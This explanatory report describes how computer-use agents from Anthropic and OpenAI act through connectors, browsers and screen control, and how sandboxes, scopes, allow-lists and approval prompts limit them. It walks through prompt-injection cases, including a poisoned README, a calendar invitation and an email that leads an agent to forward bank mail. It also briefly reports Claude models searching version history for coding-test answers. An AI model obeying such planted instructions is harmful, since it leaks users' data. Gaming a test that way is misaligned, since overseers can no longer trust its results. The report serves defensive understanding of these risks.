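# Layered control of computer-use AI: connectors, browser control, screen control, isolation and allow-listed networks

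## How an AI agent acts on a computer

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing the next. It can act on a computer in three ways. It can call a service's own functions through a link called a connector. It can read and operate web pages in a browser. It can also look at screenshots and send mouse clicks and keystrokes, which lets it use almost any program a person can use. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work combine all three.

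The three routes form tiers by precision, and an agent moves down a tier when a more precise route is missing or fails. Both companies also use safeguards, including isolated machines for running code, limits on network traffic and requests for the user's permission. Not every safeguard covers every tier. An agent may start a task inside an isolated machine and finish it by clicking on the user's real desktop, so the safety of these products depends heavily on which protections still apply at that point.

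### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and images and puts out text. To act on a computer it needs a second program, which developers often call a harness, to turn that text into real operations. The two work together in a loop, which Anthropic explains in *How tool use works*:

1. The model proposes an action. The harness has sent it the user's request and a description of each available tool, and the model replies with the name of a tool and the values to use with it.
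2. Software executes the action. The harness reads the reply and runs the matching operation, such as a database query or a mouse click.
3. The result returns. The harness adds the output to the conversation, whether that is a row of data, a screenshot or an error message.
4. The model continues. It either requests another action, which starts the loop again, or gives its final answer.

Anthropic says the model "never runs anything on its own". A request for a mouse click consists of the label "left_click" and two numbers for a position on the screen, and the pointer does not move until a program, called the harness, acts on that text. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". The harness can run on the user's computer, on a developer's server or at the AI company. For web search and some code execution, Anthropic carries out the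 model's requests on its own servers, and the developer usually learns what ran only afterwards.

With this division of labour, every action passes through ordinary software, where engineers can add checks that block the action, record it or pause to ask a person. The protection depends on the quality of those checks. If the harness runs every request unexamined, the model can do anything the harness can do.

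Current models can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* tells developers to run such a batch in order and stop at the first failure. If a person has to confirm consequential actions, the check belongs before each action in the batch, since one reply can complete a multistep operation. Anthropic's sample code caps the loop at ten rounds by default, which prevents endless repetition and the resulting charges.

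### The three tiers

Suppose a user asks an agent to post "Running ten minutes late" to a team's channel in Slack, a workplace messaging service.

With a connector, the agent calls Slack's own functions. Connectors usually work over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. To send a message, the model outputs a request containing the function's name, the channel and the text. The connector passes the request to Slack, whose servers post the message and return a short confirmation. The agent doesn't have to open a window or find a button, and the job may take a single round of the loop, or two if the agent must first look up the channel. OpenAI offers connectors to ChatGPT users in packages it calls plugins.

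With browser control, the agent reads and operates Slack's website. The harness gives the agent a screenshot and the structure of the page (its text, links, buttons and input fields), an approach Anthropic outlines in *Build production agents with computer use*. The agent opens the right channel, finds the message field, enters the text, presses Enter and reads the page again to check whether the message has appeared. This takes more rounds than using the connector. It also requires a browser logged in to Slack, and the agent can do whatever that login permits on the site, which may be much more than posting one message.

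Under screen control, the agent receives a screenshot of the desktop instead of the page's structure, and must work out from the pixels which line in the sidebar is the right channel and where the text box is. It replies with positions, counted in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot, and with text to type. Anthropic's toolset for this tier has 17 actions, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, pressing keys and zooming in on small print. To post the message, the agent clicks the channel, clicks the text box, types, presses Return and asks for another screenshot to check the outcome. If a notification has covered the text box since the last screenshot, the click lands on the notification. The advantage of screen control is that the agent can operate programs with no built-in support for automation.

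Cowork tries a connector first, then falls back to the browser and finally the screen, each less precise than the one before. In *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Anthropic bases this order on speed and reliability.

People use the word "takeover" for two opposite events, which causes some confusion. "Browser takeover" means that the agent drives the browser, and a plainer name is "browser control". A person can also take over from the agent for a step such as signing in and then give control back, which is better called a handover. According to the AI Agent Index entry *ChatGPT Agent*, users of that OpenAI product could step in and return control in this way, and the agent could also pass control to the user. OpenAI tells developers to require a handover for some steps: a person should complete the last step of a password change, and only a person should click past a browser's warning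 about an insecure connection.

### Where harm comes from, and how to limit it

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* traces the security risks of agents to three sources. The first is user misuse, in which someone maliciously or carelessly tells an agent to do something harmful, such as running a destructive command they do not understand. The second is model misbehaviour, in which the agent takes a harmful action nobody requested. For example, Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The third is outside attackers, who work through the tools, files and networks that an agent uses. An attacker might plant instructions in a software project's introductory file, the README. A connector to the code-hosting site GitHub would then load those instructions into the model's input, even if the connector had passed every malware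 check.

Anthropic observes that better models misread situations less often but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Improving a model therefore does not necessarily make misbehaviour a smaller problem.

The poisoned README is a case of prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in content the agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. This can work because the agent loop puts everything the harness returns, such as a web page, an email or a screenshot, into the same conversation as the user's request. The model has to judge which instructions to follow, and it sometimes judges wrongly. Anthropic warns developers that text on a web page or inside an image can override their instructions to Claude. OpenAI's rule is that only direct instructions from the user count as permission, and that everything on the screen is untrusted.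 The rule is sensible, but when it exists only as an instruction to the model, it depends on the same judgement the attacker is trying to corrupt. Every tier has this problem, because the agent has to read something in all of them.

Engineers therefore also try to limit what a misled agent can do. An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. An agent that can only read a company's database has a smaller blast radius than one that can also change it, regardless of how either model behaves. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could cause. It says training and other safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with every new capability and permission.

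A sandbox can limit the damage an agent can do by restricting which files, programs and networks the code inside it can reach. It may be anything from a restricted process to a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. The sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, lets the agent read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks the network by default.

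Whether an agent works inside a sandbox depends on the product as much as on the tier. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise developers who build on screen control to run it in an isolated environment. But in Cowork, the agent leaves the sandbox when it falls back on screen control, the tier with the widest reach. It clicks on the user's actual desktop, and Anthropic acknowledges that no sandbox separates Claude from the user's applications. Claude must ask before it uses each application for the first time, but in its safety advice Anthropic describes screen control as working "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools".

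Network limits help prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised sending of data out of the place where it belongs. An attacker who wants the user's files needs egress, which is network traffic that leaves an environment. An allow-list permits traffic only to named destinations, so an agent restricted to a company's own file server, for example, cannot send the files directly to a stranger's website. OpenAI recommends that developers keep allow-lists for both the actions an agent may take and the sites it may visit.

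### The products since 2024

The first products concentrated on a single tier. In October 2024 Anthropic released a beta version of computer use, a feature that gave developers screen control through its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers supplied the machine, and the reference code in Anthropic's early documentation ran inside a container, a type of sandbox. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that worked in a browser.

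ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025, took over Operator's functions and added others. *How to Use ChatGPT Agent in 2026* (Quick Online Tips, 2026) describes a virtual computer with a browser, a terminal for typed commands and access to connected apps. OpenAI hosted that computer, so the agent had no direct access to the files on the user's laptop, though its mistakes could still affect the user's online accounts.

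Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a preview for Mac users. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), it ran on the user's own computer inside an isolated VM. Claude could read, edit and create files in a folder the user chose. It could also use the user's connectors and, according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), work on websites through a Chrome extension. Anthropic added screen control on 23 March, and its *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) set out the principle that Claude uses the most precise tool first. Cowork left preview on 9 April.

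On 7 July Anthropic extended Cowork to the web and phones and began running its sessions remotely. Code now runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and the desktop app connects the sessions to local files and the user's browser. Accounts of Cowork from the first half of 2026 place the VM on the user's computer, so they don't describe these remote sessions.

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work two days later. *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) listed plugins, a browser inside the desktop app and screen control of the user's computer as features, and said that OpenAI would wind down Atlas, its separate web browser. OpenAI has since retired ChatGPT agent too and sends users to Work. Willison pointed out in *Understanding ChatGPT Work* (2026) that the name covers two rather different versions. One runs in OpenAI's cloud, and the other opens files and runs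 programs directly on the user's computer.

OpenAI and Anthropic both added browsers in late August 2026. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Work a cloud browser that can use sites behind a login without revealing the password to the model. Voorhees tried it in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (2026). Within days, Anthropic built a browser into its desktop app, separate from the user's own (Voorhees, *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* says that Claude never sees the user's tabs, bookmarks or passwords there, although users can carry over their logins site by site.

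Releases since then have mostly extended the same three tiers to more people and more software. On 15 October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's Chrome extension could act in the user's own tabs. It can send messages and fill in forms on sites where the user has already signed in, according to OKdiario's *ChatGPT ya puede controlar tus pestañas de Chrome* (2026). In November Anthropic introduced connectors that open the full version of a partner's software inside Claude, with partners including Adobe and Salesforce, according to TechRadar's *Claude can now join your weekly meeting to take notes*. These connectors make it harder to distinguish calling a service from operating its interface. On 16 November OpenAI announced agents that operate healthcare software, in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. On 20 November Anthropic began to offer screen control on its Team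 and Enterprise plans, though an administrator has to switch it on, according to Menow's *Claude peut cliquer dans vos logiciels*.

In early December OpenAI gave the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent, a browser and a desktop. Codex can now open a web application, reproduce a reported bug, change the code and check whether the bug is gone, all without using the user's computer. According to OpenAI figures reported by Punto Informatico in *Codex Cloud usa browser e desktop*, an average Codex task in the cloud now uses 3.7 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per day as one on a user's own machine. The ratio was 0.8 in the cloud version's launch week in September.

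## Connectors: acting through a service's own interface

A connector links two programs, a client and a server. The client is part of the harness in the agent's application. The server turns the client's requests into operations on a service such as a calendar. The two usually communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The current version, dated 28 July 2026, no longer requires an opening handshake or a continuing session, so each request carries its own protocol version and client identity (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

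### One call, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a half-hour budget review with a colleague, Priya, for Tuesday 15 December at two in the afternoon. The client first asks the calendar's server for a list of its tools, meaning the functions an agent may call. In the format that the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which lists the parameters and their types. A made-up entry could look like this:

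```json
{
  "name": "create_event",
  "description": "Create a calendar event and email invitations to attendees.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title": { "type": "string" },
      "start": { "type": "string", "description": "Local date and time" },
      "minutes": { "type": "integer" },
      "attendees": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } }
    },
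    "required": ["title", "start", "minutes"]
  }
}
```

The harness passes this entry to the model along with the user's request. The description mentions invitations, so the model can infer that the call will also send email. If the developer had left that out, the agent might have invited Priya by accident.

The server also needs proof that the user has agreed. MCP leaves authorisation optional, but remote servers that require it should use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without learning the password. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes a sequence that, slightly simplified, runs as follows:

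1. The client sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it, points to the place that grants access and may list the permissions required.
2. The client opens the user's browser at the authorisation server, which issues permissions for the calendar. The user signs in there and agrees.
3. The authorisation server sends a code back to the client through the browser.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that stands for the user's consent. It must also present a secret that it created before the browser opened, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
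5. The client attaches the token to every later request.

OAuth permissions are called scopes. The calendar might have one scope for reading events and another for creating them. If the user has granted only the first, the server should refuse to create an event and name the missing scope so the client can ask the user for it. Servers must also reject tokens meant for other servers, which prevents a malicious weather connector from using its own token to open the calendar.

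The model doesn't need to see the token at any point. It only has to write the tool's name and the arguments, and the client sends them on:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_event",
    "arguments": {
      "title": "Budget review",
      "start": "2026-12-15T14:00",
      "minutes": 30,
      "attendees": ["priya@example.com"]
    }
  }
}
```

The server checks the arguments, creates the event and replies. Leaving out some bookkeeping fields, the reply might be:

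```json
{
  "structuredContent": { "event_id": "evt_4821", "status": "created" },
  "isError": false
}
```

The agent now has the server's confirmation and an identifier it can use to move or cancel the meeting.

Failed calls produce two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request was faulty, such as by naming a tool that doesn't exist, and models can rarely fix these. A tool execution error describes what went wrong in the service, such as a start date in the past. Clients should show these messages to the model so it can correct the arguments and try again. A server can also reply that it first needs information from the user, such as an account name, and the client repeats the call once it has the answer.

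### Why connectors are usually dependable, and where they fail

A connector lets the agent skip the many steps of navigating a screen. Its typed parameters also catch some mistakes early, since a server can reject "half an hour" where it expects a whole number of minutes.

These checks cover only the form of a request. If the agent confuses the dates and books 22 December, the server will create a valid event on the wrong day and report success.

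Connectors also offer only the functions their developers built. The calendar's website may have a button for reserving a meeting room, but if the connector has no tool for it, the agent must use the browser or leave the room unreserved.

Poor tool descriptions can lead the model to choose the wrong tool, because it relies on them to decide which one to use. Names can also mislead it when, for example, two connectors each have a tool called "search". The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients distinguish such tools, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. The risk grows as the user adds connectors, because the model has more tools to choose between.

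### Results on benchmarks of tool use

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents make this choice. The researchers work at Scale AI, which produces training data and evaluations for AI developers. Their 1,000 tasks draw on 220 tools from 36 real servers, including those for Slack, GitHub and the note-taking service Notion. For each task the agent sees 10 to 25 tools. It typically needs three to seven of them, and another five to ten are plausible distractors, mostly from the same servers. The request never names a tool. Each task takes three to six calls, and in about a third of the tasks the later calls depend on what the earlier ones return.

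Bandi and colleagues break the correct answer into separate facts, and another AI model scores the agent's answer 1, 0.5 or 0 on each. The agent passes if its average score is at least 0.75. On a sample of 100 tasks, the grading model agreed with the majority of three human graders 78% of the time, so individual verdicts are somewhat noisy.

In the one task that Scale AI has published in full, a user asked for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls and the date and locality of the company's most engaging campaign. The model GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in the wrong data store and told the user it could not find the campaign information. GPT-5 found the campaigns in a Notion database. GLM 4.5's answer was wrong even though all its calls may have worked.

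Scores have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score in the original paper, at 62.3%. By late October 2026, the scores on Scale AI's leaderboard included 88.1% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, 87.2% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 85.8% for Claude Opus 5. The margins of error are about two points, so these results don't establish which of the three is best. Part of the rise comes from changes Scale AI made to the test in April 2026, when it upgraded the grading model, allowed for temporary faults in the tools and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Opus 4.5 now scores 69.8%, so about 18 points of the rise come from newer models.

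The leading model fails about one task in eight, and an answer can pass with a quarter of the required facts missing. Scale AI also sorted the failures of all the models it had tested, many of them much weaker than the current leaders. On average, the agent called no tool in 36% of failures, stopped partway through the task in 26%, and in 14% chose the right tool but gave it wrong arguments or left some out.

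MCP-Atlas scores probably overstate how well agents would do in everyday use, for two reasons. First, MCP-Atlas gives agents few tools to choose from. Toolathlon, another benchmark, has 604 tools on 32 servers, or about 19 per server. With six connectors of that size, a user's agent would see more than 110 tools, over four times the most that an agent sees in MCP-Atlas, unless the product filters them. Second, MCP-Atlas grades only the final answer, so an agent that reported the right figures but also changed a record it should have left alone would still pass.

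Benchmarks that check the work itself have produced lower scores, though on older models. *MCPMark* has 127 tasks in which agents must create, update and delete data as well as read it, and a script verifies the outcome. GPT-5, the best model in the original results, succeeded on 52.56% of single attempts and completed 33.86% of the tasks on all four attempts. If success were equally likely on every task and each attempt were independent, the second figure would be about 8%. GPT-5 was evidently reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which is easier to plan around than random failure if the user knows which tasks are which.

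Toolathlon's 108 tasks are longer, at around 20 turns each, and span several applications. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2026), Li and colleagues report 38.6% for the best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 20.1% for the best open-weight model. Current agents would very likely do better on both benchmarks, since Sonnet 4.5 scores 59.5% on MCP-Atlas, almost 29 points behind the leader. How much better is uncertain, because long tasks that change data give an agent more chances to make mistakes. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) also scores agents by the effects of their calls, using live servers.

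### Narrowing what a connector may do

Agents still choose the wrong tools and arguments, so it is important to limit the damage a single call can do. The simplest way is to give the agent tools that can read data and withhold those that can change it.

Scopes are a good way to enforce this limit because the service applies them and nothing the model reads can change them. A server can also list only the tools that the token permits, so an agent with read-only access is not shown any tools for writing.

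An agent's scopes can be broader than its task requires. Clients should request only the scopes they need, but permissions tend to accumulate. When a server refuses a call because a scope is missing, under the Model Context Protocol the client requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the missing one. After a long and varied task, the agent may hold permissions that its next task doesn't require.

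A scope also doesn't specify the particular action. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to developers, distinguishes between whether a client may do something and whether the user wants this specific operation now. If a user granted permission to write files an hour ago, that permission still covers whatever file the agent is about to overwrite. WorkOS recommends a separate approval tied to the exact operation.

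In Claude for Government, Anthropic's edition for public agencies, an administrator who adds a connector can also switch each of its tools on or off. Users must approve each use of an enabled tool, and they can't loosen either setting. The policy covers only the tools the administrator has listed. If the server adds a tool later, each user decides how to treat it, so a connector can gain a new way to write data after its security review.

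Cowork's Team and Enterprise plans are stricter by default about tools that can write. According to Anthropic, users must approve these tools for each task and can't allow them permanently unless the organisation permits it. Only tools that the connector labels as read-only are exempt. Most custom connectors lack such labels, so Cowork requires approval for all their tools. The default is cautious, but it relies on accurate labels. A dishonest developer could label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so MCP requires clients to treat a tool's labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

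### Local and remote connectors

How much to trust a connector depends partly on where its server runs. Anthropic distinguishes local connectors, which users install on their own machines, from remote ones, which someone else hosts. A security team can read a local connector's code and pin its version, so that only the reviewed code runs. The operator of a remote connector can change its behaviour at any time, so the user's original approval may no longer cover what the connector does.

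MCP gives only partial warning of such changes. A server can notify clients when its list of tools changes, and they can then fetch the new list. But an operator could also change what a tool does without changing the list. The "create_event" tool could start sending a copy of every invitation to a third party while its name, description and parameters stayed the same.

Anthropic maintains and continually reviews a directory of remote connectors. It advises users to treat any connector outside the directory as untrusted and to test it first with fake data, somewhere a malicious tool can't do much harm. This is sensible, but a test can't show what the connector's operator will do later.

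Local connectors also have drawbacks. Their code can be audited, but few ordinary users will read it, and in Claude's desktop app it runs outside the sandbox, with the user's own rights on the computer. Local connectors also generally skip the OAuth exchange and take their credentials from the environment they run in, such as a key the user saved in a settings file. The connector can then do whatever that key allows, which may include access to the whole account.

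### Sound connectors, poisoned documents

As the poisoned README showed, auditing a connector's code doesn't show that the documents it fetches are safe. Anthropic treats every outside resource as carrying two separate risks, harmful code and prompt injection, and points out that the usual software checks address only the first.

A stranger can send the user a calendar invitation whose notes contain instructions for an AI assistant. When the user asks about the week's meetings, the connector correctly returns the notes word for word, including the attacker's instructions. The structured format doesn't block them, because the schema requires the notes to be text and the instructions are text.

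In Claude Code and Cowork, tool calls pass through proxies, programs that can inspect the results before the model reads them. A small, fast AI model can do the checking. Anthropic acknowledges that this slows the agent down and misses some attacks, but prefers it to searching the logs later. Once malicious instructions in a document have made the agent send data out, the log shows only a successful call that the user had authorised.

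The model itself has become quite resistant to such instructions. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, according to Anthropic. Their success rate rose to 5% to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, and this figure matters more for a service that accepts messages from anyone.

### Is a mail connector safe?

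Cowork's preference for connectors rests on speed and reliability, and a mail connector shows why safety is a separate matter.

Suppose the connector can search, read and send email, and the user asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One message, sent by an attacker, contains instructions to find the latest email from the user's bank and forward it to an outside address. The agent has to read this message to write the summary. If the instructions mislead it, it makes three calls, to search, read and send. Each call names a real tool and supplies valid arguments, and the user's token covers all three, so the mail service has no basis for rejecting them. A sandbox around the agent's code doesn't prevent this, because the mail leaves through the connector. Cowork's network allow-list doesn't apply to connector traffic either.

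In this case the connector's reliability helps the attacker. An agent working from screenshots might have clicked the wrong message or lost its place in a menu. With the connector, the theft takes a few seconds, and nobody can recall the email once it is sent.

Without permission to send, the same connector would be much safer. The attacker could still distort the summary but couldn't use the connector to leak the bank's message. Read access is still risky because mailboxes receive sign-in codes and password-reset links, which an agent that can also operate a browser could use to enter other accounts.

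Some people need an agent that sends mail. The Microsoft 365 connector in Claude for Government always shows the user a confirmation prompt before it sends a message, changes a calendar event or posts in Teams, and Anthropic offers no setting to turn the prompt off. Such a prompt can stop the theft if the user notices the unfamiliar address.

Connectors protect against some accidents. A mail connector has no tool for deleting a spreadsheet, so an agent can't delete one through it even if it badly misunderstands its task, whereas an agent that controls the screen might delete one with a stray keystroke. But a connector's limits apply only to the connector. If an administrator turns off the connector's tool for sending mail and the user's browser is still signed in to the same mailbox, an agent that falls back on the browser can send mail through the website.

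## Browser control: acting on web pages

Many services have no connector, and a connector may lack a function that the service's website offers, like the meeting-room button in the calendar example. The agent can then use a browser, where the connector's scopes no longer limit it and it can attempt almost anything a person can do on the site.

How precisely an agent can act on a website depends on how it reads the page. The damage it could do depends mostly on the browser it uses and the accounts that browser can open.

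### How an agent reads a page

A website sends the browser an HTML document, which marks the page's headings, links, buttons and other parts. The browser turns it into a tree of nested elements, the Document Object Model (DOM), and draws the page from that tree. Scripts on the page can change the DOM at any time. The full DOM is awkward for a language model to read because much of it concerns layout and styling.

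Browsers also build a simpler version called the accessibility tree, which screen readers use to describe pages to blind people. It gives each element's role, such as "button", and its name. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes a set of tools with which developers can let Claude read this tree, take screenshots or extract a page's plain text. For the calendar's event page, the tree might look like this made-up example:

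```
heading "Budget review" [ref_1]
button "Delete event" [ref_2]
button "Reserve a room" [ref_3]
textbox "Notes" [ref_4]
```

The labels on the right are element references. Reserving the room takes these steps:

1. Claude asks to read the page.
2. The executor, the part of the harness that drives the browser, gives each element a reference and records which element it stands for.
3. Claude replies with the action "left_click" and the target "ref_3".
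4. The executor looks up that element and clicks it.
5. The executor returns a short confirmation. It can add a screenshot or a fresh copy of the tree, so Claude can see what happened without asking.

Some pages have thousands of elements, so Claude can ask for only the interactive ones or for one part of the tree. It can also search by description, such as "add to cart button", and get up to 20 matches. Anthropic recommends reading the tree before taking a screenshot, since the tree often uses fewer tokens and includes references that Claude can act on immediately. A screenshot is better when the page's appearance matters, as with a chart.

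### Why references are more exact than coordinates

Suppose Claude works from a screenshot instead and decides to click the point where "Reserve a room" appears. Before the click arrives, a banner loads at the top of the page and pushes everything below it down. The click hits "Delete event", which is now at that point. The executor has no error to report, because it clicked where Claude told it to. With a reference, it would have clicked the right button in its new position.

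References also make some errors visible. A reference is valid until the tab loads another page or the DOM changes substantially. If Claude uses it after that, the executor should return an error with an instruction to read the page again. An outdated coordinate triggers no such error, because every point on the page is always a valid place to click.

This protection depends on the developer's code. Anthropic's servers can't detect an outdated reference, and if the developer renumbers the elements while Claude still has the old numbers, its clicks will go to the wrong places without any error. Playwright, a browser automation tool, also responds to an outdated reference with an error and a suggestion to capture the page again. Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* calls references more reliable than coordinates for most web applications and reserves mouse positions for elements that the accessibility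 tree doesn't expose.

A reference ensures that the agent clicks the element it chose, but the choice can still be wrong. Names in the tree come from the website's code. If a careless or dishonest developer names a purchase button "Continue", an agent that reads only the tree can't tell that the name is misleading.

Some content has no useful entry in the tree. Maps and drawing programs often paint their whole interface as a single image, a video of a remote desktop is only pixels, and frames from other websites (iframes) can be missing. Claude then falls back on screenshots and coordinates within the browser. This is much less precise, and a misplaced click can press the wrong button on the site. It can't land in another program, because the coordinates cover only the page.

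Anthropic turns off two of the more powerful tools by default because a malicious page could exploit them. One uploads files. If the executor accepted any file path, a page could get Claude to upload a private document to the attacker's site, so Anthropic tells developers to accept only files from a folder set aside for the task. The other runs JavaScript that Claude writes. This code has all the page's privileges, including access to its cookies, so Anthropic recommends enabling the tool only in sessions that hold no credentials.

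Websites can also reduce the need for an agent to read the page by providing tools it can call directly. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT Work has supported such tools since 31 August 2026 through a standard called WebMCP. The agent calls a function, as with a connector, but the user doesn't have to set up a separate connection. Site tools work only on supporting websites opened in the desktop app's built-in browser.

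### Where the browser runs

AI companies have built agents that act in the user's own browser, in a separate browser in the company's desktop app, or in a browser on the company's servers.

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, works in the user's own Chrome with the accounts already logged in there. ChatGPT has a similar extension, which also supports Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, opens a hidden tab in the user's copy of Edge. Microsoft states that the agent has exactly the same access to websites as the user. As of June 2026, this feature was off until an administrator enabled it.

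The desktop apps of Claude and ChatGPT each contain a separate browser with its own cookies. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* recommends the built-in browser for web tasks that users want to hand off while they do something else, and the browser extension for work on a page they already have open. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* makes a similar distinction and recommends the Chrome extension when a task needs the user's existing logins.

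ChatGPT Work also has a cloud browser that runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, this browser can't use the tabs, saved passwords, cookies or extensions on the user's device.

| | User's own browser | Browser in the desktop app | Browser on the provider's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Claude in Chrome, ChatGPT's extension, Copilot Cowork in Edge | Claude's and ChatGPT's built-in browsers | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser |
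| Whose logins it holds | The user's, for every site where they are already signed in | The user's, for sites where they sign in inside the app; Claude can also import logins | The user's, for sites where they sign in through the cloud browser |
| What persists | The user's ordinary cookies and sessions | Cookies and sessions on the user's computer, separate from their main browser | Cookies and sessions on a remote computer, until they expire or the user clears them |
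| Reaches private networks | Yes, wherever the user's computer can | Usually, because it runs on the user's computer | Normally not |
| Works with the computer off | No | No, and the app must be open | Yes, until it needs the user |

The entries on private networks depend mainly on where each browser runs. A company's internal wiki, for example, may accept connections only from inside the office network. An agent that uses the browser on an employee's laptop can open the wiki, but one that uses a browser on a remote computer normally can't. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives reading an internal dashboard as an example of what ChatGPT can do in Chrome. The cloud browser is therefore less useful for office work, but an attacker who misleads its agent can't use it to explore the user's home or office network.

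Using the employee's own browser also helps employers, because Copilot Cowork inherits the restrictions that already apply in Edge, including web filtering and data loss prevention rules. If one of these blocks a step, the agent reports it and suggests how the user could do it by hand.

In Claude Cowork, the agent can move between two of these placements. If the user's preferred browser isn't available, Claude tells them and continues in the other one. It asks before switching only if the user has asked for a particular browser by name. Someone might choose the built-in browser to keep Claude away from their accounts, then start a task from their phone and forget that the desktop app is closed. If their Chrome extension is connected, the task could continue in Chrome, where they are signed in. The notice gives them little protection if they are doing something else and don't see it.

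Some controls carry over. On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic applies an organisation's lists of allowed and blocked sites to both browsers. Administrators can also switch off either browser to prevent fallback to it. ChatGPT users, however, manage website access separately for Chrome, the built-in browser and the cloud browser, so someone who blocks a site in one should check the other two.

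### Signing in to ChatGPT's cloud browser

The cloud browser couldn't sign in to websites at first. A July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* said that it accepted no credentials and that a task stopped if a site required a login. OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August for Plus and Pro subscribers. It now works like this:

1. The agent reaches a supported login page and pauses.
2. A separate AI model checks the request, and the place where the user's details will go, for signs of phishing.
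3. The user sees the website's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live page.
4. The user enters a username and password in OpenAI's form, by hand or with a password manager, and a security code if the site asks for one.
5. The form sends these details directly to the remote browser. The model doesn't see the username or password, and OpenAI doesn't store them.
6. The agent continues in the signed-in session.

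If the form doesn't work, ChatGPT can prompt the user to take over. The user opens a link, operates the cloud browser directly and then lets the agent continue.

It is worth keeping the password away from the model, because an agent that has it might reveal it later or type it into a fake page. Showing the password as dots on the screen doesn't always hide it from the agent. In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner, two computer scientists at the University of Washington, tested seven browsers with built-in or added AI agents. Their paper, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, lists the ability to read masked input, such as passwords, among the risks they found.

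Sign-in was unreliable when it was new. Voorhees couldn't get the feature to work in Safari on his Mac. Some websites' security measures blocked him, and sometimes the screen froze when ChatGPT asked him to take over. He had more success on his iPhone. He signed in to one simple site through the form, and on another he took over to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated programs). The agent then found and analysed the data he wanted. One person's experience a day after launch can't establish a success rate, and OpenAI may have fixed some of these faults since.

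OpenAI can't fix all of them by itself, because websites can refuse automated visitors. A site that works normally in the user's own browser may reject the cloud browser. An agent in the user's browser avoids many login pages because the user is already logged in. Copilot Cowork hands control to the user only in certain cases, such as a CAPTCHA, a security code or an expired session. It then brings its hidden tab to the front and waits.

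### Importing logins into Claude's browser

Users of Claude's built-in browser can sign in to websites directly or copy existing logins from another browser by importing its cookies. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser and receives back with each later request. After someone signs in, the site typically sets a cookie that identifies the session and treats requests carrying that cookie as the user's own, so another browser with a copy of the cookie can open the account without the password.

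The import covers Chrome, Edge, Brave, Chromium and Firefox on Macs and Linux, and only Firefox on Windows. Users choose which sites to include, but the default seems to have changed. When Anthropic launched the browser in August 2026, it said the import left out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless users chose to include them. By late November, its support page described a list in which every site starts selected and users clear the ones they don't want. The list labels banking, email and sign-in provider sites and puts them at the top.

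If a user clicks straight through, the November default copies their most sensitive accounts into Claude's browser, whereas the August default left them out. The labels help people who read the list, but many will probably accept the default. Single sign-on accounts matter especially because one login can open dozens of other services. Claude blocks some high-risk sites, so some imported accounts may be unusable.

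The new default also fits poorly with Anthropic's advice. On the same support page, Anthropic strongly advises users not to let Claude manage financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data in either browser. It also warns that when a user signs in to something in the built-in browser, it remains available to Claude in future Cowork sessions on that computer.

Cookie import is on by default for Team and Enterprise plans too, except in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. If an administrator turns it off, users can't import more cookies, but those already imported stay until they expire or the user clears them. An organisation that turns import off after staff have used it should also tell them to clear their browsing data.

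1Password, a password manager, can fill in a login for Claude once the user approves the request in the 1Password app. The password goes straight into the page and never enters the model's input, so the user doesn't need to copy cookies to keep it from the model.

### What a hidden password doesn't prevent

ChatGPT's form and 1Password both protect the password, but neither limits what the agent can do after signing in.

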